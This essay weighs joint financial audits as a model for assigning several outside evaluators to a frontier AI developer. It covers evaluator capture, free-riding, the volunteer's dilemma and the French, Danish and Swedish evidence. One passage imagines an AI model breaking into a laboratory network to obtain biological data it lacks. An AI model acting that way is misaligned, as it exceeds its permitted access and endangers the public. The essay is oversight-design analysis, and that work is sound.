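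Marnet and colleagues' proposal requires the second team to examine how the other reached its judgements. They think dividing the work is not enough, and they warn that ordinary cross-review "might deteriorate into box ticking". They also prefer to pair different kinds of firm, such as a Big Four firm and a smaller one, because groups of similar people are more likely to convince each other of a mistaken view. According to the summary of Marnet's later review, *Joint Audit & quality, a study by Oliver Marnet* (2021), the benefit likewise depends on how the joint audit is designed.

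Most of the research behind this argument concerns single audits or human judgement in general. It is stronger evidence that auditors have these biases than that a second firm corrects them, and Marnet and colleagues offer their idea for others to test. The idea still seems plausible, and embedded AI evaluators may need such a check even more than auditors do, because they work alongside the developer's staff.

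### How much a second evaluator reduces the risk

Suppose Corvane's model has a serious fault, and Ash has a 0.3 chance of staying silent about it. Ash might miss the fault, explain it away or give in to pressure. Birch also has a 0.3 chance of staying silent, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both stay silent is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Adding a third independent evaluator with the same chance of silence would lower this to 0.027.

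This works only if Corvane cannot choose between the evaluators' reports. If it could publish whichever report it preferred, it would need only one of the two evaluators to stay silent. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, compared with 0.3 for a single evaluator, so two evaluators would be considerably worse than one. Laffont uses the same arithmetic to compare a system in which two officials must both approve a project with one in which either can.

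Requiring both evaluators to approve also makes it more likely that a safe model is blocked. If each evaluator independently has a 0.1 chance of objecting to a safe model, the chance that at least one objects is 0.19. Laffont's analysis favours double approval when bad projects are common and mistakes are very harmful, and he gives public health and security as examples. Dangerous AI models seem to belong in the same category.

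The figure of 0.09 also assumes that Ash and Birch fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several checkers fail at once. For instance, Corvane might withhold the same internal document from both of them. Suppose that half of each evaluator's 0.3 comes from a shared cause like this and the other half from problems of its own. The chance that both stay silent is then about 0.15 + 0.15² = 0.1725, almost twice as high as before. (This is a common approximation. If the evaluators can fail separately only when the shared cause is absent, the answer is closer to 0.176.)

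| Number of evaluators | Chance that all stay silent if their failures are independent | Chance that all stay silent if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.1534 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.1501 |

Birch is still worth having in the less favourable case, because it cuts the risk by more than 40%. A third evaluator would add very little. Corvane's critics would do better to target the shared cause, because halving it to 0.075 would reduce the risk with two evaluators to about 0.0975.

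Adding more evaluators cannot bring the risk below 0.15 while the shared cause remains, because the cause that silences both Ash and Birch will also silence the added evaluators. Several evaluators are harder to capture than one only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons.

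## The case that several evaluators dilute responsibility

The calculation that the risk of silence would fall from 0.3 to 0.09 assumed that Ash would behave the same way after Birch arrived. But critics of joint audits think that each checker changes its behaviour, mostly for the worse, once it knows about the other.

In their version of events, Ash skips an expensive biology experiment because Birch will probably run something similar, and Birch skips it for the same reason. Both notice that the model's answers about one pathogen became oddly worse in the last week of training. Asking about it would mean an unpleasant meeting with Corvane, so each waits for the other to ask. Corvane learns that Birch is more relaxed about scoring partly correct answers, and takes all such questions to Birch. Neither evaluator checks whether the model could break into a laboratory's network to get the biological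 data it lacks, because Ash covers biology and Birch covers networks. Nobody has taken a bribe or lied, but when a journalist later asks who judged the model safe, Ash mentions Birch's findings, Birch mentions Ash's, and Corvane mentions both.

### Who makes this case

According to Marnet and colleagues, Britain's FRC warned in 2010 that the two firms in a joint audit might be confused about who was responsible for what, rely on each other's effort and blame each other for poor work. It also saw a risk of "client arbitrage", in which a company plays the firms off against each other over a difficult judgement. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Auditors* (2011) quotes Stephen Haddrill, then the FRC's chief executive, as saying that some French companies found joint audits a "nightmare" because the auditors "spend all their time passing the buck". The committee was not convinced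 that joint audits would improve accounts, although it recorded French companies' view that their joint auditors worked well together.

*Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) reports that when the European Commission consulted on joint audits in 2010, many investors and company associations feared a lack of clear lines of responsibility. In the same consultation, the Big Four emphasised cost and the smaller firms emphasised quality, so each group's argument suited its own business.

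An anonymous Big Four partner cited the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) as a warning because its enormous fraud took place while it had two auditors. For years, though, those auditors examined different parts of the group. A 1992 report to the US Senate by John Kerry and Hank Brown found that neither had the right to audit all of it, and that this helped the bank hide its frauds. BCCI therefore shows what can go wrong when auditors divide a group between them, but it is poor evidence against having two firms review each other's work.

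### Why each firm may do less

The economist Bengt Holmström explained the general problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He studied teams whose members choose their own effort while outsiders see only the joint result. Each member bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit, so it does too little. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the entire result among the members can fix this.

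For example, Tessier could spend another day checking Valmore's stock. The day costs €1,000 and reduces the compensation that the auditors can expect to pay for mistakes by €1,600. A lone auditor would do the work. If Tessier and Roche split any compensation equally, Tessier saves only €800 and skips the work. Tessier would do the work if it had to pay 70% of the compensation, but Roche would then save only €480 from a similar day's work. Each firm needs to save at least €1,000, which means paying at least 62.5% of the compensation, so no split would lead both to make the effort.

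Holmström's remedy is an outsider who can penalise every member of a team when the result is bad, by more than the loss if necessary. A regulator could do this, but two firms that only divide their losses cannot.

In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014), Deng, Lu and colleagues present what they call the first theoretical study of joint audits, which centers on free-riding. They compare audits by one big firm, by two big firms, and by a big firm with a small one. A big firm can improve its evidence more cheaply than a small firm, and it bears a larger share of the costs if the accounts turn out to be wrong, because it has more reputation to lose and attracts more lawsuits.

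In a hypothetical example, each unit of evidence reduces the expected loss by €40,000. Firms run the easy tests first, so each unit costs more than the last. A big firm pays a total of €1,000 times the square of the number of units it collects, and a small firm pays twice as much for the same number. Each firm stops when another unit would cost it more than it would save.

| Auditors | Share of the loss | Units of evidence | Total |
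|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Two big firms | 50% each | 10 each | 20 |
| One big firm and one small firm | 75% and 25% | 15 and 2.5 | 17.5 |

Two big firms each do half as much work as one would alone, so the total stays the same. The work costs €200,000 instead of €400,000 because neither firm has to do the expensive later tests. In the mixed pair, the small firm is the main free-rider, since gathering evidence costs it more and it has less to lose. The big firm also does less because it no longer bears the whole loss, and the small firm does not make up the difference.

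This is the pattern that Deng and colleagues find in their more general model. Two big firms produce evidence as precise as one firm's, for a lower fee, while a mixed pair produces less precise evidence than one big firm. The mixed pair may also be cheaper than a single big firm, so a client that cares more about the fee than the evidence might prefer it. (The model leaves out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could make either pair more expensive.)

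The European Commission favoured mixed pairs in 2010 because they would help smaller firms enter the market. Marnet and colleagues also prefer them, as a protection against shared mistakes. But Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani (2021), whose work Forvis Mazars quotes, also conclude from a game-theoretic model that free-riding is most likely when the auditors are dissimilar. It may be hard to find a pair different enough to catch each other's mistakes and similar enough for both to do the work. AI evaluators would face this problem on almost every topic, because Ash is the stronger evaluator in biology and Birch is stronger in network security.

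An earlier (2012) version of Deng and colleagues' model also covered opinion shopping. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, it suggested that a client with two auditors can look for the more agreeable answer without dismissing anyone, and that the two firms have a reason to please the client because they compete. Valmore might reward Roche's flexibility with a larger share of next year's work. The problem should be worse when the accounts depend on many debatable judgements and when one auditor's approval is enough to settle them. The French rule limits it by requiring each firm to reach an opinion on the whole accounts, so Valmore still has to convince Tessier.

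### When more guards make a site less secure

Outside accounting, the political scientist Scott Sagan has made the best-known argument against adding checkers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce.

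One of Sagan's reasons is diffusion of responsibility, which he calls "social shirking". Another is "overcompensation", in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) gives the space shuttle Challenger as a possible example. NASA knew that the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were unreliable. But each seal had a backup, and no failure had ever breached both, so NASA was confident enough to launch. Corvane's own safety team might make a similar mistake by running fewer tests because two outside evaluators are coming.

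Sagan illustrated shirking with a numerical model, which Bunn (2004) describes and criticises in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In the model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards would each be 0% effective. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion of its current level, such as 15% or 5%. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

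| Guards | Each newcomer subtracts 15 points | Each newcomer reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each newcomer reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards are better than one in every column, including Sagan's. His model is therefore a stronger argument against large groups of checkers than against pairs. Bunn pointed out that there was no public data on how much guards actually shirk, and he suggested using mock attacks to find out.

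Bunn also noticed that people can be braver when they have others beside them. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. An evaluator that expects support might likewise be more willing to confront a developer. But Bunn also reported signs that plants rushing to add guards had overworked their staff and lowered their hiring standards. Suddenly requiring several evaluators for every frontier model could have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues list growing quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges for AI auditing.

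### How much effort a pair can afford to lose

Suppose a lone evaluator has a 70% chance of detecting a serious fault in Corvane's model. If Ash and Birch both do the whole evaluation, and each independently has a probability *d* of detecting the fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *d*)². The pair does better than the lone evaluator if *d* is more than 1 − √0.3, or about 0.45, so each evaluator's chance of detecting the fault could fall by more than a third before the pair did worse.

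A pair that splits the work without any overlap has no such margin. Any given fault lies in only one evaluator's half, so the chance of finding it is simply *d*. If relying on each other lowers this from 70% to 65%, the pair does worse than one evaluator would. (Specialisation might raise *d* instead, which is the best argument for splitting the work.)

A joint audit with cross-review is somewhere between the two. If Tessier's chance of finding an error in its own part falls to 60%, Roche has to catch a quarter of the errors Tessier misses to bring the combined chance back to 70%. If Tessier's chance falls to 50%, Roche has to catch 40% of them. Those rates are hard to reach for a reviewer who reads the file without repeating the tests.

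Whether two checkers would relax this much depends partly on how burdensome they find extra effort. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models a team whose members all look for the same error and are all penalized if nobody finds it. Each member's effort matters only if everyone else misses the error. This becomes less likely as the team grows, so each member puts in less effort and misses the error more often.

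The total risk can then rise or fall. If halving a checker's chance of missing an error always takes the same effort, whether from 40% to 20% or from 20% to 10%, the extra checker and the reduced effort cancel out exactly. Where a lone checker would miss 30% of errors, two checkers would each miss about 55%, and together they would still miss 30%. Each would catch about 45%, the same detection threshold as before. Adding a checker helps if each halving takes more effort than the last, and does harm if it takes less.

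Looking for faults in an AI model probably gets harder as the obvious ones run out, which favours having a second evaluator. An exception could be when an evaluator has to spend months building a good test but can then find many faults with little further work. If two evaluators each hope that the other will build the test, neither may do so.

### Waiting for the other to object

Finding a fault helps only if someone reports it. Suppose Ash and Birch have found the same fault and both want Corvane to fix it. If either objects publicly, each gains 100 points, but whoever objects loses 25 because its relationship with Corvane suffers.

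Suppose an objection gives every evaluator 100 points, but the one who objects loses 25. A lone evaluator would always object, because it would gain 75 points. With two evaluators, each would prefer the other to object, so that it gains the full 100 itself. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone follows the same strategy and nobody can do better by changing it, each evaluator stays silent with some probability *q*. Objecting always gives 75 points. Silence gives 100 points unless all the others are silent too, so with *N* evaluators it gives 100 × (1 − *q*^(N−1)) on average. The two averages must be equal, or everyone would choose the better option, so *q*^(N−1) = 1/4 and the chance that nobody objects is *q*^N = (1/4)^(N/(N−1)).

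| Evaluators | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 4 | 63% | 16% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |

The chance that nobody objects approaches 25% as the number of evaluators grows. It also rises quickly with the number of points an evaluator loses by objecting. If that loss is 75 points instead of 25, a lone evaluator still objects every time, but two evaluators both stay silent 56% of the time. A developer could therefore silence a pair without making it unprofitable for either of them to object.

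Still, the lone evaluator looks perfect here only because it gains more than it loses by objecting. If Corvane could make it lose 120 points by withholding the next model, the evaluator would say nothing, which is the problem that led people to propose several evaluators.

The dilemma also disappears if the benefit of objecting goes to whoever objects, as with the reward in Kofman and Lawarrée's model. The dilemma also has other equilibria, in which one evaluator always objects and the rest never do. The evaluators could settle on one of these if they all knew whose job it was to object.

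### Liability, cross-review and signed dissent

Supporters of joint audits can answer that joint liability, as in France, gives each firm a reason to check the other's work. In The CFO's *Joint audits*, researchers who compared French, Italian and British companies suggest that this kind of risk may make both firms cautious, even when one nominally leads.

But if both firms can afford to pay, each bears only its own share of the loss, and the free-riding Holmström described returns. A firm has the strongest incentive to monitor its partner when the partner could not pay, so a big firm may watch a small one closely. Disciplinary penalties are more useful here because the regulator can punish both firms for one failure without dividing a fixed sum between them. Some free-riding remains even then, since everyone in Cheng's model faces the full penalty and still makes less effort when others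 join.

Liability for AI evaluators would also have to fit with the legal protection that Brundage and colleagues want for evaluators that work in good faith. They would protect only evaluators that follow established best practices, and only if the protection leaves no gap in liability. If those practices included a duty to check a partner's work, an evaluator that failed to do so could lose its protection.

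Cross-review deals more directly with low effort, because an evaluator who skips a test has to explain the gap. But a firm can also do the review badly, as the French disciplinary cases showed. Evaluators in AI would need the developer's permission to see each other's confidential evidence.

Signed dissent is the best answer to the volunteer's dilemma. If Ash and Birch must each publish a conclusion on the same claim, Ash cannot leave the objection to Birch, because readers will see that Ash approved the model. The European Commission suggested in 2010 that joint audits would need a way to settle or disclose differences of opinion. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to permit dissent, but an evaluator that is allowed to dissent can still wait for another to do it. Requiring each evaluator to state a conclusion would remove that option, but it would do little about low effort,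 because an evaluator that never ran the test would have no results on which to base a dissent.

### One lead evaluator

Sceptics can also point to the alternative of a single evaluator with deep access to the developer. It would bring in specialists where it needed them, but it alone would be responsible for the conclusion.

Group audits already make one firm responsible. A multinational's main auditor often uses other firms to check foreign subsidiaries. Under the international standard, ISA 600, the main auditor must direct and review their work, and it remains responsible for the opinion on the whole group, including the subsidiaries that other firms checked.

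Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for frontier AI. Where one organisation lacks the expertise for an audit, they propose subcontracting or a consortium of organisations that combine their skills. They present these as ways to get enough breadth, not as alternatives to independent second opinions. Only subcontracting clearly leaves one organisation in charge. Unless a consortium names a lead, its members could shift responsibility onto each other as easily as any two auditors could.

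A lead evaluator could notice dangers that span several specialties, such as a model that breaks into a network to get biological data. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to look at the whole company, because risk can come from the combination of models, hardware and management decisions even if each looks acceptable separately. They would give auditors access to the model's internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

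Apollo Research goes further and argues that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee. It points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. A developer may be willing to give this access to one trusted team but not to four. If sharing access would reduce each evaluator's chance of finding a fault from 70% to less than 45%, a single evaluator with full access would be better than two that duplicated all their work.

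The obvious weakness is capture, because Corvane would again need only Ash's silence, and Birch might hesitate to contradict Ash if Birch depended on Ash for its next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This second checker would be above the lead evaluator instead of beside it, so the two would have less opportunity to leave work to each other.

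Much of the alternative's appeal depends on that body, because a lead evaluator that Corvane chose and nobody inspected would be a single point of failure. In the meantime, specialists could provide some protection if their contracts let them publish their findings unedited. Ash would still be responsible for the verdict, but it could not suppress Birch's objection.

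## Whether joint audits improve audit quality

Supporters of joint audits expect two firms to catch and report more errors than one, while critics expect them to catch fewer because each relies on the other. Researchers have tested these predictions on real companies' accounts for about 20 years. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they have studied three different questions: whether two auditors do better than one, what kinds of firm make the best pair, and how evenly a pair should divide the work. Only studies of the first question, which compare joint audits with single audits, can show whether the second auditor was worth hiring.

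### How researchers measure the quality of an audit

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem in the accounts and report it, which is now the usual definition. An auditor needs competence to discover a problem and independence from the client to report it. Capture mainly threatens reporting, although a captured auditor may also avoid looking for problems. Outsiders cannot see the problems an auditor found but did not report, so researchers look for signs of audit quality in what companies and auditors publish.

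The most popular sign is abnormal accruals. A company's profit includes money it has not yet received, such as sales on credit, and managers can inflate it by recording sales that customers will never pay for or by overvaluing old stock. Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality*, use a formula based on working capital, which is roughly stock and unpaid customer bills minus the bills that the company itself owes:

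abnormal accruals = this year's working capital − (last year's working capital ÷ last year's sales) × this year's sales

Suppose Valmore has total assets of €1 billion. Last year it had €50 million of working capital and €500 million of sales, and this year it has €75 million and €600 million. At last year's ratio it would need only €60 million of working capital, so €15 million, or 1.5% of total assets, is abnormal. Valmore may have invented some sales and its auditors allowed it, or it may have stocked up before launching a new product. The formula gives 1.5% in both cases, and Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues accept that models of this kind have limited power to detect manipulation.

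The other measures have their own blind spots.

| Measure | Why it might reflect the audit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Profit just above last year's | Managers hate to report a fall, so many tiny rises suggest that auditors let them adjust the figures | Some tiny rises are genuine |
| Going-concern opinions | The auditor writes the warning, and clients dislike it | Whether the warning was right, and how good the audits of healthy companies are |
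| Write-downs | Managers put off admitting that an asset has lost value, and an auditor can insist | Whether the asset had really lost value |
| Restatements | A company that corrects its old accounts admits that the audit missed something | Errors that nobody ever finds |

Of these measures of audit quality, going-concern opinions most directly reflect the auditor's own decision. But they are rare in small markets, and as of 2013 Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues knew of no joint-audit study that had used them. Restatements are also too rare to help much.

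### The comparison that France cannot provide

Every French company that publishes consolidated accounts must have two auditors, so researchers can't test the effect of joint audits by comparing these companies with similar French companies that have one.

Many researchers therefore compare French companies with foreign ones, estimating how much the French accounts differ after allowing for size, debt, growth and other factors. But French companies differ from foreign ones in more than having two auditors. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues point out that French auditors also serve fixed six-year terms and are banned from selling other services to the companies they audit. Both rules could make even a sole auditor more independent. Other national differences could just as easily hide a real benefit of joint audits.

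Denmark dropped its two-auditor rule in 2005, so researchers can compare audits before and after the change, but other accounting and audit rules changed in the same period. Where joint audits are voluntary, researchers can compare companies under the same laws. But those companies chose how many auditors to have, and a company with nothing to hide may be more willing to pay for a second one.

### Two auditors against one

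Comparisons between countries mostly find no difference in audit quality. André, Broye, Pong and Schatt (2016) studied listed companies in France, Italy and the UK from 2007 to 2011. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, reports that they found abnormal accruals were no smaller in France. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues object that André's team mixed large and small companies, in proportions that probably varied between countries, and that the UK and Italy differ from France in many other ways.

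Garcia-Blandon and colleagues tried to improve on this by studying only large companies, from 16 European countries. They had 2,013 observations from 2009 to 2016, each covering one company for one year, and 282 were French. Abnormal accruals averaged 2.0% of assets in France and 2.6% elsewhere, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other differences between the companies. It became significant, in France's favour, when they left out Britain and Ireland, but was again not significant when they kept only countries with legal systems similar to France's, which is probably the fairest comparison.

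Their other measure made France look worse. The odds that a company's profit would rise by 2% or less were about 2.4 times as high for a French company as for a similar foreign one, and the difference persisted in every group of countries they tried. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues call this the first evidence that mandatory joint audits might go with lower quality. It does suggest that two auditors don't stop managers from nudging a small loss of profit into a small gain. But it could also mean that French managers are keener than others to report steady growth, and would do it even more with a single auditor. (The paper's introduction describes the result as a greater likelihood of restating earnings, which it did not test.)

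Denmark's rule change also had no visible effect. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) followed non-financial listed companies from 2002 to 2010 and found no significant link between having two auditors and abnormal accruals. Holm and Thinggaard (2018) found the same for the years around the change. They also surveyed Danish finance directors, most of whom thought one Big Four firm did as good a job as a pair.

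These Danish studies avoid comparing different countries, but they are limited as evidence about the French rule because many of Denmark's second auditors did very little. Removing them could hardly have made the accounts much worse, so the studies are better evidence that nominal second auditors are useless than that hard-working ones are.

The clearest favourable result comes from Sweden, where most companies can choose whether to have a joint audit. Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues (2012) studied listed and private companies from 2001 to 2007. Those with two audit firms had smaller abnormal accruals and better credit ratings, and they seemed less likely to become insolvent. They also recognised bad news in their accounts more promptly than good news, which accountants call conservatism and usually regard as a virtue.

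Zerni and colleagues knew that better companies might be choosing joint audits, so they matched private companies that had two auditors with similar ones that had a single Big Four auditor. There were too few listed companies to match in this way. Matching can account for differences in size or debt, but not in managers' honesty. The lower risk of insolvency among the jointly audited companies is another reason for caution, because a second auditor can do little to make a company solvent. Some of these companies were probably in better financial shape already.

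The strongest recent evidence for the French rule comes from *Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large sample of European companies. It found that French auditors were more willing to issue going-concern opinions, and that audit risk, the risk of approving accounts that are materially wrong, was lower in France. The paper argues that joint auditors charge more because they put in more effort, and that this effort improves audit quality.

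This matters because a going-concern opinion can frighten lenders and customers, which gives an auditor that wants to please its client a good reason not to issue one. But Biswas and colleagues compare France with other countries, and France's six-year auditor term alone might lead auditors there to issue more warnings. More warnings are also an improvement only if they go to companies at real risk of failing.

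An experiment on the same kind of judgement suggested the opposite. In *Who's Watching*, Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander asked senior auditors and partners from a Big Four firm in the Netherlands to assess whether a company could stay in business. Some expected a joint audit, some an internal review by their own firm, and some no review. The three groups considered about the same number of facts and took about the same time. Those expecting an internal review were significantly more sceptical than the others, and those expecting a joint audit were the least sceptical.

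Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that the experimenters suggest joint auditors may relax because they share the blame. This is the diffusion of responsibility that critics fear, and it counts against Marnet's argument that expecting another firm's review makes auditors think harder. National differences cannot explain the result, because all the auditors were Dutch. However, they were imagining a joint audit rather than doing one, and joint audits are uncommon in the Netherlands. A French auditor who has had to defend weak evidence to a real co-auditor might behave differently.

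These findings are little help in judging whether joint audits prevent rare, serious failures, which is the main purpose of a protection against capture. Suppose auditors give in to a client over something serious in one of every 200 audits, and a second auditor halves that rate. Garcia-Blandon's 282 French company-years would then contain an average of 0.7 such cases instead of 1.4, and average accruals would barely change. Counts of accounting scandals can't settle the matter either, because scandals are too few and the counts depend too much on who gets caught. H3C argues that France has had relatively few scandals, and the Dutch market regulator has also treated this as a sign that joint audits help. However, H3C told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that it had never empirically evaluated the effect of joint audits on quality.

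### Which pair works best

Researchers can avoid national differences by comparing different pairs of auditors within France, but they still have to account for why companies chose those auditors.

*Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) examined French listed companies in 2003. It focused on abnormal accruals that raised profit, because managers usually want those. These accruals were smaller at companies with one Big Four auditor than at companies with none, and smaller still at companies with two. This suggests that Big Four firms restrain managers more than smaller firms do. But Big Four firms were also more common at companies with many scattered shareholders, who may watch managers differently from a controlling family. The study also covered only one year.

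Lobo, Paugam and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Conservatism*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at goodwill. Suppose Valmore pays €100 million for a Spanish company whose identifiable assets, such as buildings and patents, are worth €60 million. Valmore records the other €40 million in its accounts as goodwill. If the Spanish business then does badly, Valmore has to write the goodwill down, which reduces its profit. Managers can often avoid a write-down by forecasting a recovery, if the auditors believe them. Goodwill made up more than a quarter of total assets at the large companies in the study, so managers have a considerable temptation to make such forecasts.

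The working paper covers 91 large non-financial companies from 2006 to 2009, or 316 company-years. Companies with two Big Four auditors wrote down assets more often overall, in 52% of years against 35% for mixed pairs of one Big Four firm and one smaller firm. But they did so less often when a write-down was probably necessary, which matters more for audit quality. One sign that a write-down is needed is a market value below book value. In those cases, companies with mixed pairs took a write-down 67% of the time, against 43% for companies with two Big Four auditors. This difference remained after Lobo and colleagues allowed for other differences between the companies.

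They also checked how many of 40 items of information each company disclosed about its goodwill tests. They reasoned that any competent auditor should know what the rules require, so one who lets a client leave things out probably lacks independence rather than skill. This is one of the few attempts to measure something close to capture. In bad years, companies with two Big Four auditors tended to disclose less, while those with mixed pairs disclosed more. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three signs of a bad year, though only weakly for one of them.

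The published version, *The Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Audit Quality* (2017), adds that clients of mixed pairs, in which a Big Four firm works with a smaller one, took larger write-downs when performance was poor. Lobo and colleagues think the Big Four firm in a mixed pair has to be stricter because it would suffer most of the damage from a scandal. Two Big Four firms would share that damage, so each has less reason to confront the client.

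Self-selection probably does not explain the result. The companies that chose two Big Four firms tended to be larger and to have more institutional investors, and such companies usually have more cautious accounts. The result also grew stronger in most of the tests that corrected for this. A more serious problem is that nobody outside the companies knows which goodwill had lost its value. A low share price during the 2008 financial crisis might have reflected investor panic, in which case the Big Four pairs may sometimes have been right to allow no write-down.

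Studies disagree about whether two Big Four firms are better or worse than a mixed pair, and the difference in years does not explain why. An earlier study by Marmousez also found that two Big Four firms were slower to make clients report bad news, and it used data from 2003, as Francis and colleagues did. The choice of measure seems more important, since Lobo and colleagues found no difference between the pairs when they used abnormal accruals. Two large firms may be good at checking routine transactions but less willing to tell an important client that its biggest acquisition was a mistake.

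Garcia-Blandon and colleagues' results slightly favour using two Big Four firms. Compared with foreign companies, French companies had 2.8 times the odds of reporting a tiny rise in profit if they had mixed pairs and 2.0 times the odds if they had two Big Four auditors, but this gap is small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. Most of the academic experts who advised Dijkgraaf and colleagues thought that the choice of pair affects quality and that two Big Four firms would probably do best.

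### Whether equal shares help

France's regulator prefers a balanced division of work between the two auditors, so that neither becomes a figurehead. *Joint Audits* (Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß, 2018) found that a more balanced division was associated with lower-quality accounts and higher fees. If that finding is right, one of the main safeguards in the French system may be doing harm.

The study covered companies in two French stock market indices, the CAC Large 60 and the CAC Mid 60. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that its data run from 2009 to 2012, though their appendix mistakenly lists the companies as Danish. Companies whose joint auditors had more equal shares of the audit had larger abnormal accruals. They also showed more signs of cosmetic earnings management, which means nudging a figure past a round number, such as reporting a profit of €39.8 million as €40.1 million.

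This kind of nudging leaves a statistical trace. In many natural collections of numbers, about 12% have 0 as their second digit and about 8.5% have 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. If companies often push a profit of 39 up to 40, there will be too many zeros and too few nines. Haak and colleagues looked for such deviations in the profits of companies with balanced and unbalanced audits. One of the two groups did not differ significantly from the expected pattern when all digits were tested together, but Haak and colleagues argue that a few suspicious digits are enough to suggest nudging.

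Splitting an audit evenly could plausibly harm its quality in two ways. The firms may coordinate poorly, since two firms that each do half the audit have more to explain to each other than a leading firm and a junior one. They may also free-ride. In the earlier example based on Deng and colleagues' model, a big firm that bore 75% of the loss and a small firm that bore the rest collected 17.5 units of evidence. They would collect only 15 if each bore half. If a firm's share of the loss roughly follows its share of the work, a more equal split between a big firm and a small one shifts responsibility to the small firm, which is less efficient at finding evidence.

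There are also good reasons to doubt that balance caused the problem. Haak and colleagues did not know how many hours each firm worked, so they used each firm's share of the fees instead, which can be misleading. Tessier, for instance, did 60% of the hours on Valmore's audit but received 71% of the fees, so Haak and colleagues might have counted a balanced split of the hours as unbalanced.

A company's complexity could also produce this pattern. Suppose Valmore buys a large foreign competitor and gives Roche more work because Tessier cannot cover it all. The auditors then split the work more equally, fees rise, and the merger disrupts working capital, which the formula may count as abnormal accruals. The merger, rather than the more equal split, would have caused both the higher fees and the abnormal accruals.

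A later test did not confirm the result on quality. *Joint audit work allocation in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) covers 347 non-financial listed companies in France and Morocco and also uses fee shares to measure the division of work. In France, the division of work had no significant link with quality, and fees were higher for unbalanced rather than balanced audits. In Morocco, less balanced audits had lower quality and took longer. The effects were minimal among large companies, which Haak and colleagues had studied. For most types of auditor pair, the division of work also had no link with quality, which counts against the idea that equal shares are particularly harmful for mixed pairs.

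The 2018 result therefore looks too fragile to justify abandoning the French preference for balance. But the regulator also lacks good evidence for that preference, at least within the range of splits that French companies normally use. Raising a second auditor's share from 5% to 30% may make a large difference, because the firm starts to do real work, while raising it from 30% to 50% may make almost none. The first effect would be hard to detect in French data, since the regulator always objects to a split as lopsided as 95% to 5%.

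How two auditors divide their work cannot show what would happen if one of them left. Both studies suggest that their results can inform the choice between joint and single audits, because an unbalanced joint audit resembles a single one. But a French firm with 25% of the work still has to assess the risks for itself, review its partner's files and sign the report, and a company with one auditor has no second firm doing this.

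### What the literature reviews conclude

The comparison of two auditors with one has the most evidence, from several countries and kinds of study. The best guess is that requiring a second auditor makes little difference to ordinary accounts, though Biswas and colleagues give some reason to think it may produce more warnings about failing companies. Studies that compare different pairs of auditors make cleaner comparisons, because all the companies can come from one country, France, but the results depend on how audit quality is measured. The evidence about how the two auditors divide the work is the weakest, because there are only a few studies and they all use fees as a rough guide to who did what.

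Most reviewers of the research are unconvinced that joint audits improve audit quality. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found limited evidence in 2013 that they do, and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) calls the academic evidence inconclusive. Dijkgraaf and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the vast majority of studies found no effect, with exceptions in Sweden and in Egypt, where the study covered only 32 companies. They weighted studies by journal prestige, a crude measure of quality, but their conclusion does not seem to depend on this weighting.

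Velte (2017), in *What do we know about empirical joint audit research*, is the exception. He counted the results of 11 studies of audit quality and concluded that most showed a positive effect. He describes eight as favourable and three as finding no effect. But three of the favourable studies, including Francis and colleagues', compare different pairs of joint auditors, not joint audits with single audits. A fourth concerns audits led by two partners, who may belong to the same firm. That leaves four favourable studies and three that found no effect. Two of the four are the small Egyptian study and a survey of 35 auditors in Austria and Germany.

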